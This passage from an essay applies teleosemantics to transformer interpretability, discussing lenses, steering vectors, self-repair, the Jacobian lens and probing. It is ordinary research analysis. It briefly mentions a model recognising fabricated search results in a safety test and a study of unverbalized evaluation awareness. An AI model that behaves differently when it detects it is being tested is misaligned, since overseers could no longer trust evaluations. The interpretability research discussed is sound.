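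nostalgebraist warned that the logit lens shows only some of the information in the stream, so these results don't establish that the stream is a running guess that the unembedding could read at any point. A model could also rotate its vectors between layers and compute the same thing, and the lens would then show nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens, like the more recent Jacobian lens, therefore transforms the intermediate state before applying the unembedding. The need for this step suggests that the unembedding's weights alone don't show what an intermediate direction will do.

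### What a direction would represent

On this view, a direction represents something close to "this token comes next". Suppose the unembedding's function is to give the next token a high logit, and a direction raises the logit of "Paris". During training, raising that logit lowered the loss when "Paris" came next and usually raised the loss when another token did. "Paris" coming next is therefore a Normal condition for the unembedding's success, and the direction represents that condition. A direction that raises many logits would represent that one of those tokens comes next, and a larger component along it would correspond to a stronger prediction.

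This content is about text. If a training document falsely says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a direction that favours "Sydney" at that point is accurate, because "Sydney" is the next token. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that the internal states of language models can be about the world beyond language. Someone who accepts that conclusion would need to explain how a state whose only consumer predicts tokens can also be about cities.

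Tokens also don't correspond one-to-one with meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the unembedding has one vector for "bug", whether the word means an insect or a software fault, but separate vectors for near-synonyms and translations. Token identity therefore doesn't distinguish the senses of one word or show what different words have in common.

He et al. offer a partial remedy. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a small selection of learned directions, on the unembedding's vectors. This let them split a token's score into contributions from features that many tokens share. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect", and the features that contributed most concerned software defects. To test the method on other ambiguous words, they chose eight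 features for each sense and predicted the sense whose features contributed most. The predictions were correct 89.9 per cent of the time, averaged over senses, compared with 40.8 per cent when they chose the features using shuffled labels.

A defender of this view could therefore say that a direction means "a word for a software fault comes next". The unembedding adds all these contributions into a single score for "bug", which doesn't distinguish the word's two senses. But a feature for software faults would also tend to raise the scores of related words, and the pattern of scores across the whole vocabulary could distinguish the two senses.

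### Mallory on word embeddings

The closest philosophical precedent concerns a much simpler kind of network. In a talk at Umeå University, the philosopher Fintan Mallory applied teleosemantics to language models, starting with word2vec because it has no attention heads or fine-tuning. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec in 2013, and it was one of the first widely used algorithms for producing word embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for individual words.

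In the version of word2vec called skip-gram, the network takes a word and predicts which words appear near it. Each word w has a vector e_w, and each possible neighbour k has an output vector c_k. The basic model is

P(k | w) = exp(e_w·c_k) / Σ_j exp(e_w·c_j)

where the sum runs over all possible neighbours. A transformer's unembedding produces probabilities in the same way, with h_final in place of e_w. The training is similar too. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) describes how skip-gram pulls together the vectors of words that share neighbours and pushes a word's vector away from those of randomly chosen words.

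In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory uses a consumer-based theory to argue that word embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe a situation and direct a response. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. According to Mallory, an embedding's descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which a word appears.

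The reasoning can be reconstructed by treating word2vec's output layer as the consumer, though Mallory's own reasoning may differ. Suppose the vector for "coffee" gives a high score to "cup". The output layer predicts well only if "cup" tends to appear near "coffee". That tendency is a Normal condition for the layer's success, which makes it the vector's descriptive content. The vector also causes the output layer to raise the score of "cup", and this is its directive content. Facts about the drink enter the explanation only by influencing what people write.

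Mallory also distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features. He argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, in which systematic changes to a representation produce corresponding changes in what it represents. For instance, if the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen", the contexts where "man" and "woman" appear should differ in much the same way as the contexts where "king" and "queen" appear.

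A deep network differs from word2vec in two ways. A word2vec embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, so its content concerns the word's contexts in general. A residual-stream vector belongs to one position in one text, so its content would concern what comes next at that position. More importantly, the output layer is the only consumer of a word2vec embedding because nothing lies between them, whereas a direction in the middle of a transformer has many candidate consumers besides the unembedding.

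Mallory's own account of transformers gives attention heads an important role as consumers. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, he argues against looking for a single kind of representation in a network. He suggests that both directions and the distances between activations, as computed by an attention head's QK circuit, carry content. A relation between two vectors represents something only if some operation uses it, and attention heads perform such operations. If that is right, treating the output layer as the only consumer may suit word2vec but miss some of a transformer's representations.

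### Steering at the last two layers

The unembedding should be the most likely consumer of features near the end of the network, where few other components remain. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested this region with steering vectors. They froze the model, added one vector at every token position after a chosen layer, and trained the vector with reinforcement learning to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with layers counted from zero.

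| What Sinii and colleagues trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| A vector after the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| A vector after the penultimate layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| A vector between the last layer's attention and MLP | 38.8 | 19.9 |
| The best vector after any one layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| A vector after every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
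| The whole model | 43.8 | 26.4 |

A vector added after the last layer can affect only the unembedding. In Qwen, the token most closely aligned with this vector was "To", and the vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with that word. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, the unsteered model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. "This token comes next" therefore describes the vector well. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where no token was closely aligned with the vector.

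Sinii and colleagues then tested how the penultimate-layer vector works. When they moved it past the whole last layer, so that it reached only the unembedding, it performed about as well as the last-layer vector. When they moved it past only the attention part, it kept more than half of its benefit in Qwen and about 70 per cent in Llama. In Qwen, also adding the vector to one head's values recovered the rest, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys made little difference. Because the vector was the same at every position and attention weights sum to one, this head passed on the same vector wherever it attended.

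Sinii and colleagues could thus replace this contribution with a vector trained directly after the attention part, which performed about as well as the penultimate-layer vector in both models. In Qwen, the penultimate-layer vector therefore acts on the unembedding directly and through the last MLP, largely bypassing attention. Llama is less clear, because no single head accounted for the missing benefit and several may contribute together. So the unembedding isn't the only important consumer, even one layer from the end.

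This result doesn't carry over to the middle layers. After the penultimate layer, only one attention layer and one MLP stand between the vector and the unembedding. After layer 14 of Qwen's 28 layers, thirteen of each remain. These later layers change the shift that an added vector causes, and by layer 26 that shift had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with the vector trained for that layer. Middle-layer vectors also produced the best results in both models, so the later layers used them in a way that the unembedding alone could not. Sinii and colleagues note that the effects of these vectors are harder to trace to a single component.

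Another of their findings is more favourable to the view that the unembedding is the consumer. In Qwen, vectors added at any layer before the last changed the final state in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The unembedding therefore received much the same change, even though the vectors took different routes through the network.

### Directions that work through other components

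The main objection is that many directions in the middle layers barely affect any token directly. Gao and Gao found a clear case when they studied how models learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. For example, a model might see several sentences about pleasant experiences labelled "foo" and several complaints labelled "bar", and then have to label a new sentence. They measured the model's answer as the difference in log-probability between the two labels, in nats, where each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

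In Qwen3-4B, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write a signal at the last position about the new sentence's class. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt whose final sentence belonged to the other class moved the answer by 0.53 nats. When Gao and Gao held the queries of all heads in layers 24 to 35 at their original values, only 0.04 nats of the effect remained, and holding the late MLP layers fixed as well left 0.01. The signal therefore works almost entirely by changing where later heads attend.

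Direct logit attribution would find almost no content in this signal. Even if it found some, it couldn't link the signal to a fixed token, because swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the examples also swaps the correct label for each class of sentence. Gao and Gao also found that 64 per cent of what the two heads wrote lay in the directions that later heads' queries use to match classes, compared with 4 per cent for a random set of directions of the same size.

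Other directions matter only at later positions. At each label in the examples, the model stores the class of the preceding sentence, and heads at the end of the prompt read this information through their keys. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class moved the final answer by 2.87 nats, and changing only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 produced 2.35 nats of this shift. The unembedding also reads the stream at the label token, but its output there predicts the start of the next example, so it can't explain why the stored class is useful.

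Defenders of the view reply that the heads and MLP layers are only intermediaries. A formula from Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, shows why this is attractive. Leaving out layer normalisation and whatever else was already in the stream, the effect of a head's output a on the logits at its own position is

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and R(a) is what later components compute after receiving a. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. The unembedding appears in both, and the same holds for effects at later positions, so nothing changes the model's output without passing through it.

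In the second term, however, the unembedding multiplies R(a), which may point in a completely different direction from a. The later heads respond to the signal about the sentence's class by retrieving a label, and the unembedding responds to that label. On Millikan's theory, a consumer performs its function by responding to the representation itself, so the heads are better candidates than the unembedding for the consumer of the class signal.

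The fact that training scores only the logits doesn't imply that the unembedding consumes every feature. Natural selection favours a frog's visual signal only through its effects on survival and reproduction, but Millikan doesn't conclude that the frog's reproductive organs consume the signal. Similarly, the loss helps explain why training kept a component, but not which component uses a given direction.

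How much the unembedding reads directly also depends on the model. Gao and Gao examined twenty heads in Qwen that find and copy the matching label. With rare words as labels, replacing these heads' outputs moved the answer by 1.08 nats. When the inputs to the last six layers were held fixed, 0.39 nats remained, so about a third of the effect went straight to the unembedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, fixing the inputs to the late layers did not reduce the effect of the corresponding heads at all. The unembedding is therefore a plausible consumer of what such heads write, especially in Llama. A defender who wanted to call it the consumer of the earlier class signal too would have to count the components that compute R(a) as part of the consumer, which would then be the whole later network.

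## The view that the whole later network is the consumer

Treating every component that computes something between a direction and the logits as part of the consumer removes the need to choose among the direction's readers. For a direction in the stream after layer 20 at some token position, the consumer would consist of layers 21 onwards, at that position and all later ones, together with the unembedding. These components jointly compute one function from the states of the stream after layer 20 to the logits. On this view, the direction represents something because the whole function responds to it. Which head or neuron responds first is a detail of how the consumer works, like the order in which the muscles of a frog's tongue contract.

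One argument for the view is that a single component can't use a representation in the required sense. Another is that experiments often fail to divide a direction's effect among the components that read it.

### What a receiver must be able to do

In 2012, Rosa Cao proposed that a system must be competent and flexible to receive meaningful signals. It is competent if it can gain rewards from its environment by acting on the signals, and flexible if a given signal doesn't rigidly fix its response. She concluded that signalling between single neurons is at best weakly meaningful. According to Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Cao describes the world in which a neuron can act as consisting only of other neurons and their supporting cells. Groups of neurons in sensory areas have the same problem, because other receivers stand between them and the muscles. Only a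 system that runs from external inputs to external outputs is fully competent.

By this standard, an attention head looks much like a neuron. A name mover head takes in vectors and adds a vector to the stream, and nothing good or bad happens to it as a result. Training adjusted its weights when the model made errors, so one could call a low loss its reward. But the head could influence the loss only through later components, just as a sensory neuron can influence the world only through the motor system. An MLP layer is in the same position, even though it has thousands of neurons.

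Attention heads are not very flexible. A direction that enters a head through its values always leaves as the same output vector, scaled by an attention weight. MLP layers are somewhat more flexible because their neurons have thresholds, so the effect of one direction can depend on what else the stream contains.

The later network as a whole is more flexible. The class signal that Gao and Gao traced in Qwen leads to "foo" in one prompt and "bar" in another, depending on how the examples use the labels. The case for calling the later network competent is also stronger, because its output leaves the model and can change what it receives next. When a chatbot runs, a program picks a token from the model's probabilities and feeds it back as the next input. Pretraining, the first stage of training, lacks this loop because the next input comes from an existing text regardless of what the model predicted.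 The loop is present in reinforcement learning, where the model's own tokens determine its reward.

But Cao's conditions may rule out the later network too. She requires a system that runs from external inputs to external outputs, and the layers after layer 20 start from a vector that earlier layers computed. Taken strictly, her argument favours treating the entire model as the receiver, perhaps along with the software that runs it. That receiver would include the components that wrote the direction, so it's hard to see the direction as a message from one system to another, which is how Millikan thinks of representations.

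In a published comment on Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, Cao also mentions a much weaker standard, that of the philosopher Brian Skyrms's models of signalling. A receiver in these models need only respond differently to different signals and do better or worse as a result. A head clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether changes to its weights during training count as its own gains and losses. Cao has doubts about applying such models to successive stages of processing in the brain, and these doubts extend naturally to the successive layers of a transformer.

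Artiga replies that the demands for competence and flexibility belong to Cao's own version of teleosemantics, in which a receiver must be an agent and a producer needs no function. Millikan's version requires both the producer and the consumer to have functions, but neither has to be an agent, so a head could be a consumer without gaining anything for itself. The argument from competence therefore has little force against someone who accepts Millikan's theory as it stands.

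He agrees, however, that complex cognition strains a theory built on pairs of one sender and one receiver. Neurons in the central nervous system usually receive input through thousands of synapses, and some have as many as 100,000. Many inner states are also isolated, because other inner states trigger them and they lead only to further inner states. The brain also has many feedback connections, through which later stages affect earlier ones. The middle layers of a transformer are just as densely connected and isolated. Feedback is less of a problem, because later layers can't affect earlier ones within a single run, except through the tokens that the model produces.

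Artiga proposes extending teleosemantics with models from evolutionary game theory, which show how signalling systems can arise and stabilise among many interacting parts. He doesn't conclude that the whole brain is the receiver. Isolation and dense connections thus explain why someone might want a larger consumer, but they don't require it to be the largest one available.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a standard for language models that also refers to the system as a whole. It sets three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies similar criteria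 to the task of judging whether faces show the same expression. An inner state carries the information that two expressions match, the system needs this information to produce the right output, and an error in the state helps explain a wrong output.

Harding's use criterion leaves open which component uses the information, so it is compatible with both the view that the whole later network is the consumer and the claim that the system uses the information through one head. Harding's criteria also depend on the task, so the same activations could represent a property in one task and not in another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations.

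### Direct and total effects

The empirical argument starts from the difference between a direction's direct effect on a logit, which leaves out the responses of later components, and its total effect, which includes them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared the two in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed a layer's contribution by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts.

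In most layers, McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer's output did less damage than the layer's direct effect, even though removal could also disrupt the layers that follow. After they removed the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the favoured token than before. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the favoured token's score, also lowered it less after a removal. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

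McGrath and colleagues describe two simple circuits in which the direct and total effects differ. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x normally equals an input u. In the self-repair circuit, f is 0 when x = u and becomes u when anything disturbs x. In the erasure circuit, f always equals −x. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both circuits, at u with self-repair and at zero with erasure, so x has a direct effect on y but no total effect.

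For example, suppose a direction raises the logit of the right answer by 2.0 directly and by 1.0 through an attention head, and lowers it by 0.5 through an MLP layer. Removing the direction should lower the logit by 2.5. But if a backup head that had contributed nothing adds 1.5 once the direction is gone, the logit falls by only 1.0.

| Contribution to the logit | Direction present | Direction removed | Change |
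|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Through the head | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Through the MLP layer | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| From the backup head | 0.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. Here it is −1.0 − (−2.0) = 1.0. This is the 1.5 from the backup head plus the 0.5 that the MLP layer no longer subtracts, minus the 1.0 that the first head no longer adds.

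The changes in the last column add up exactly, so researchers can divide the loss among the components afterward. But testing components one at a time causes a problem. Removing only the backup head doesn't change the loss, and removing only the direction raises it by 1.0, but removing both raises it by 2.5. No fixed contributions from the direction and the backup head fit all three results. Edge patching has the same problem because it also tests one reader at a time.

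GPT-2 small behaves like this on the name task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores the correct name 2.57 logits above the incorrect one, and that removing three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

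Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. The two can have the same activation and gradient, and removing either one can have no effect. Their method therefore measures how much the effect of removing each head grows once the name movers are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score was 0.40 when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, which indicates that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

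Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models and found self-repair in many later layers on ordinary training text, not just on artificial tasks. The repair was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss of the head's direct effect. They ask whether a head is irrelevant or important if it has a large direct effect but removing it changes nothing. This question matters less if the whole later network is the consumer, because the total effect then measures the consumer's response and doesn't need to be split into parts.

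### Whether self-repair counts against individual consumers

Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from other components compensating for the one removed. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so layer normalisation divides it by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If the divisor falls by about 2 per cent, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that this could restore an average of around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers, although they treat the figure as rough. They warn that removals put the model into states it may never enter on any text, and that this may partly explain self-repair. The total effect of a removal therefore includes responses that played no part in training, and on Millikan's theory such responses can't determine content.

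Backup heads may also have ordinary functions. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names on other texts in the intact model. When they gave the backups the residual-stream state that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names on the original task too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the first one to act usually removes the need for the others. If so, the signal has several potential consumers, and the text determines which one acts.

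The most recent account makes the effects look easier to divide. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four chat models, including Llama and Gemma, to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of these neurons' signal and measured the contribution of later components to the verdict. If a component were a backup that switches on in an emergency, its contribution should stay flat until the signal becomes weak enough and then rise. Most contributions instead followed a straight line:

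E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is absent and −1 when the neurons take the value they would have for the opposite verdict. The constant "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is its response to the signal. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, γ was negative, so the component opposed the signal even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted lines at three signal strengths, and these explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation in contributions at two strengths in between, depending on the model.

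On this account, the backup head in the worked example has own = 1.5 and γ = −1.5. Halving the direction would reduce the other three contributions from 2.5 to 1.25, but the head would add 0.75, so the total loss would be 0.5. If the head instead switched on only when the direction was completely removed, the loss from halving would be 1.25.

If most self-repair works like this, it is a weak argument against treating heads and MLP layers as consumers. The backup head is then an ordinary reader with a negative response, and the total effect of 1.0 is the sum of 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5. Ahmad and colleagues also found that γ tends to be larger in magnitude when a component's reading weights align more closely with what the signal's neurons write. But their evidence comes mainly from one kind of judgement. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven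 opposed the signal.

Even if some components are true backups for others, that wouldn't show that individual components aren't consumers. A person who loses a kidney can stay healthy because the other one works harder, but both kidneys were filtering blood before the loss. Self-repair is a good reason to measure total effects before calling a direction unimportant, but it gives much less support to the claim that only the whole later network is a consumer.

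### The Jacobian lens

If the whole later network is the consumer, there should be a way to describe its response to a direction without tracing every path. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced one, called the Jacobian lens. It is named after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in a function's input change its output.

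Each layer adds its output to the stream, so h_{k+1} = h_k + F(h_k), where F is what the layer computes. A small change δ in h_k therefore changes h_{k+1} by about (I + D)δ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and D contains the derivatives of F. With two layers left, the change in the final vector is

(I + D₂)(I + D₁)δ = (I + D₁ + D₂ + D₂D₁)δ

The term I is the direct path to the unembedding. D₁ and D₂ are the paths through one layer, and D₂D₁ is the path on which the second layer responds to what the first one wrote. The sum in brackets is the Jacobian. In a real model, attention also carries the change to later positions, so there is a separate Jacobian for each pair of an earlier position t and a position t′ that is the same or later. The lens averages them all:

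J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards and 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. This produces one matrix for each layer ℓ. Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single text mixes how the model generally responds to a direction with how it uses that direction in that text.

The lens reads the stream at layer ℓ by multiplying the state h by J_ℓ, then applying the final normalisation and the unembedding. The single matrix J_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers. Ignoring normalisation, a direction v gives a token the score u·(J_ℓ v), where u is the token's unembedding vector.

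In the earlier toy model, the unembedding vectors are (3, 1, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, −1, 0) for "London", so the direction (0, 0, 1) has no direct effect on any of these tokens. But if a later layer reads this direction and adds (1, 0, 0) to the stream, the Jacobian maps (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1), which scores 3 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0 for "London". The logit lens would miss this effect because it replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix, which keeps only the direct path.

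If the layer in the same example adds (1, 0, 0) on half of all texts and (−1, 0, 0) on the rest, the two cancel when averaged and all three scores are zero, even though the direction affects the answer on every text. Gao and Gao's class signal could behave this way.

The lens also captures self-repair only if the repair is gradual. For the direction in the earlier example, the derivative would be 1.0, matching the true loss, if the backup head responded linearly. It would be 2.5 if the head did nothing until the direction had completely disappeared.

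Other researchers have used the lens to interpret directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by their scores and also approximates a direction as a sum of a few token vectors from the lens. *U-Space* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, points out that the average Jacobian is specific to one version of a model but doesn't depend on the task. That fits the idea of a single consumer whose general response researchers can measure once and apply to any direction.

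### Early, middle and output-aligned layers

The later network doesn't respond to every layer's states the same way. The Anthropic researchers applied the lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering them by depth from 0 to 100, and found three bands.

| Measure | Before about layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After about layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Mostly near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
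| How sharply the lens singles out a few tokens | Hardly at all | Clearly | Less clearly |
| How often nearby positions share a top token | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |

In the early band, the lens gives mostly noise. In the middle band, which the researchers call the workspace, it tends to show concepts that are neither in the text nor about to appear in the output. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" at a later layer and "seven" at a still later one. In the last few layers, it showed "edly", the next piece of the word. The researchers call these motor layers because their states drive the next token.

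This pattern helps explain why the unembedding seems a plausible consumer only near the end of the network. In the last band, the Jacobian is close to the identity matrix, so a direction's total effect is close to its direct effect. In the middle band, the two effects can differ greatly.

The boundaries could be an artefact of the lens, so the researchers looked for the first boundary without the lens. They replaced one word in a sentence with a mixture of the embeddings of two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the stream's state shifted smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. So something about the processing does change near that depth, but this test can't rule out that earlier layers contain something the lens should find.

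*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) later used the band as a starting point for another model, translating the range of 38 to 92 per cent into layers 24 to 58 of the 63 at which it fitted a lens. The original researchers note that the transitions are more gradual in some models, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

The lens has limits that matter for any claim about what the later network consumes. It has one vector for each token, so it can represent a multi-token concept only indirectly. It measures the effects of small changes, which can differ from the effects of large ones. It detects only content that the model might put into words. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the task was to predict the word, "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top tokens, although the model correctly predicted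 an adjective. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear. The later network clearly used the grammatical information in both cases, but the lens showed it only in the second.

The lens misses most of the residual stream. Roughly 25 token vectors are active at once in the middle layers, and combinations of about that many never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the stream beyond what random directions would explain. The rest includes much of the information that the later network needs for grammar and other routine processing. The lens therefore describes only part of the consumer's response, and it is most informative about the part that can lead to speech.

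### One consumer for every state

One objection to this view is that it gives every direction in the stream after layer 20 the same consumer, whether the direction concerns grammar, refusal or the capital of France. If the consumer's function is to predict the next token, that function is also the same for every direction. Identifying the consumer then doesn't seem to explain why one direction represents Paris and another represents a request for a recipe.

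Artiga gives an example of how choosing too large a receiver can hide differences. Some neuroscientists hold that a small brain region is dedicated to recognising faces. In a study that seemed to count against this, people learned to identify unfamiliar objects called Greebles. Afterwards, part of the right side of their brains no longer responded significantly more to faces than to Greebles. Defenders of the face region replied that this part included a neighbouring area that specialises in bodies. On Artiga's reading, the receiver in the study was too large, and a smaller one might have shown the preference for faces. He takes this as evidence that researchers can have good reasons for choosing one receiver over another. The later network of a transformer could similarly contain a head that responds very selectively to one feature, and an average over all components might not reveal it.

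A defender's best reply is that content depends on how the consumer responds to each state, as well as on what the consumer is. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls, for example, all have the same listeners but differ in content because each requires a different response. Similarly, many directions could differ in content because the same later network responds to each differently.

The later network does respond differently to different directions, as the Anthropic researchers showed by swapping them. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model chose soccer, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the amount of the "Soccer" vector in the stream with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector and left the rest unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as languages and animals, such swaps brought the new item into the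 model's top five answers 88 per cent of the time.

They then tested directions found without the lens. For each concept, they took the state of the stream just before the model answered a request to talk about that concept and subtracted the average state for other concepts. They split the result into a combination of sixteen token vectors from the lens and a remainder. The token-vector part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but exchanging it succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength. Two vectors of equal size in the same layer can have very different effects on what the later network outputs.

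The response also depends on the situation. When the researchers added the vector for "lightning" to a user's message, the model's reply mentioned lightning at the point where it had to state whether it detected an implanted thought, and not earlier. Cao requires this kind of flexibility, which would be hard to achieve with a single head. The researchers also found that many later components respond strongly to such vectors, which raises the separate question of what a state means when the components that read it respond in different ways.

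The reply answers the claim that a single consumer can't tell states apart, but how the network responds to a state doesn't settle what the state represents. Claude Opus 4.5 once received fabricated search results during a safety test, and the lens showed "fake" as the model read them. The underlying direction might represent that the results are fabricated, that someone is testing the model, or only that the word "fake" may soon be useful. Any of these could make the model more likely to say "fake". Millikan would choose between them by asking which condition explains why responding in this way worked during training.

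It is also unclear where the consumer begins. A direction written at layer 10 usually remains in the stream at layers 15 and 20, with less of the network left after each. The direction would then have a different consumer at every layer, each one containing the next. Starting the consumer immediately after the component that wrote the direction works when there is only one such component, but several layers often add to the same feature, and then some of the later network is also part of the producer.

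## The view that no particular consumer has to be found

If a direction can represent something without having a consumer, we don't need to decide where a consumer begins and ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories hold that content depends on the functions of the systems that "produce or use" a representation, which leaves room for theories based on the producer alone. Other theories require use but attribute it to the system as a whole, so we don't need to decide which of a direction's readers is the consumer.

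### Present, usable and used information

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that some later process could read. At Level 3, the system must actually use it. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because they think each suits different research.

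Information can be useful without being in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Conversely, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form even though texture doesn't help the rat find food.

Researchers often test for a usable format with a linear probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. In neuroscience, this test assumes that neurons further along could compute a similar sum. The assumption is safer for a transformer, where every component that reads the residual stream begins by multiplying it by a matrix. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present and that a later component could read it in one step.

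A probe's success doesn't show that any component of the model reads the direction. The probe reads it, but researchers added the probe after training, so its success doesn't explain why the model writes the direction, just as a hawk's ability to find scrubwrens by their trills doesn't explain why scrubwrens trill. A probe also can't distinguish between properties that occur together. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and Baker and colleagues note that at Level 1 such a neuron equally represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture.

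### Information that a system contains but doesn't use

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, uses a small circuit to show that information can be decodable without being used. The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and two internal variables. D₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they don't. D₂ is 1 if both pairs of inputs match or neither does, and the output copies D₂. The table shows the results that probing and intervening would give across the 16 possible inputs.

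| Variable | Best accuracy at predicting whether the first pair matches | Inputs on which flipping the variable changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| D₂ | 8 of 16 (chance) | 16 of 16 |

Nothing reads D₁, and the circuit would behave the same without it. But a researcher who relied on the probe would conclude that the circuit uses D₁ to track the first pair.

Trained networks show similar gaps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encoded linguistic properties their training task didn't require. It also cites Elazar and colleagues, who found that a probe's accuracy at detecting a property doesn't necessarily track how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. In the human visual system, researchers can likewise decode an object's category from activity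 in many areas, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object.

The concept swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such a gap in a large model. Most of the variance in each concept's direction lay outside the Jacobian lens's token vectors, yet swapping that part succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for the token-vector part. The researchers found these directions by subtracting average states, which is also a common way to build a probe, so a probe built this way would rely mostly on activity that had little influence on the answer. That activity may still matter for other outputs, so the result shows only that the model made little use of it in this task.

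Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. They add that even a clear effect doesn't establish what the component does, because several explanations of its function may predict the same effect.

### What makes an error an error

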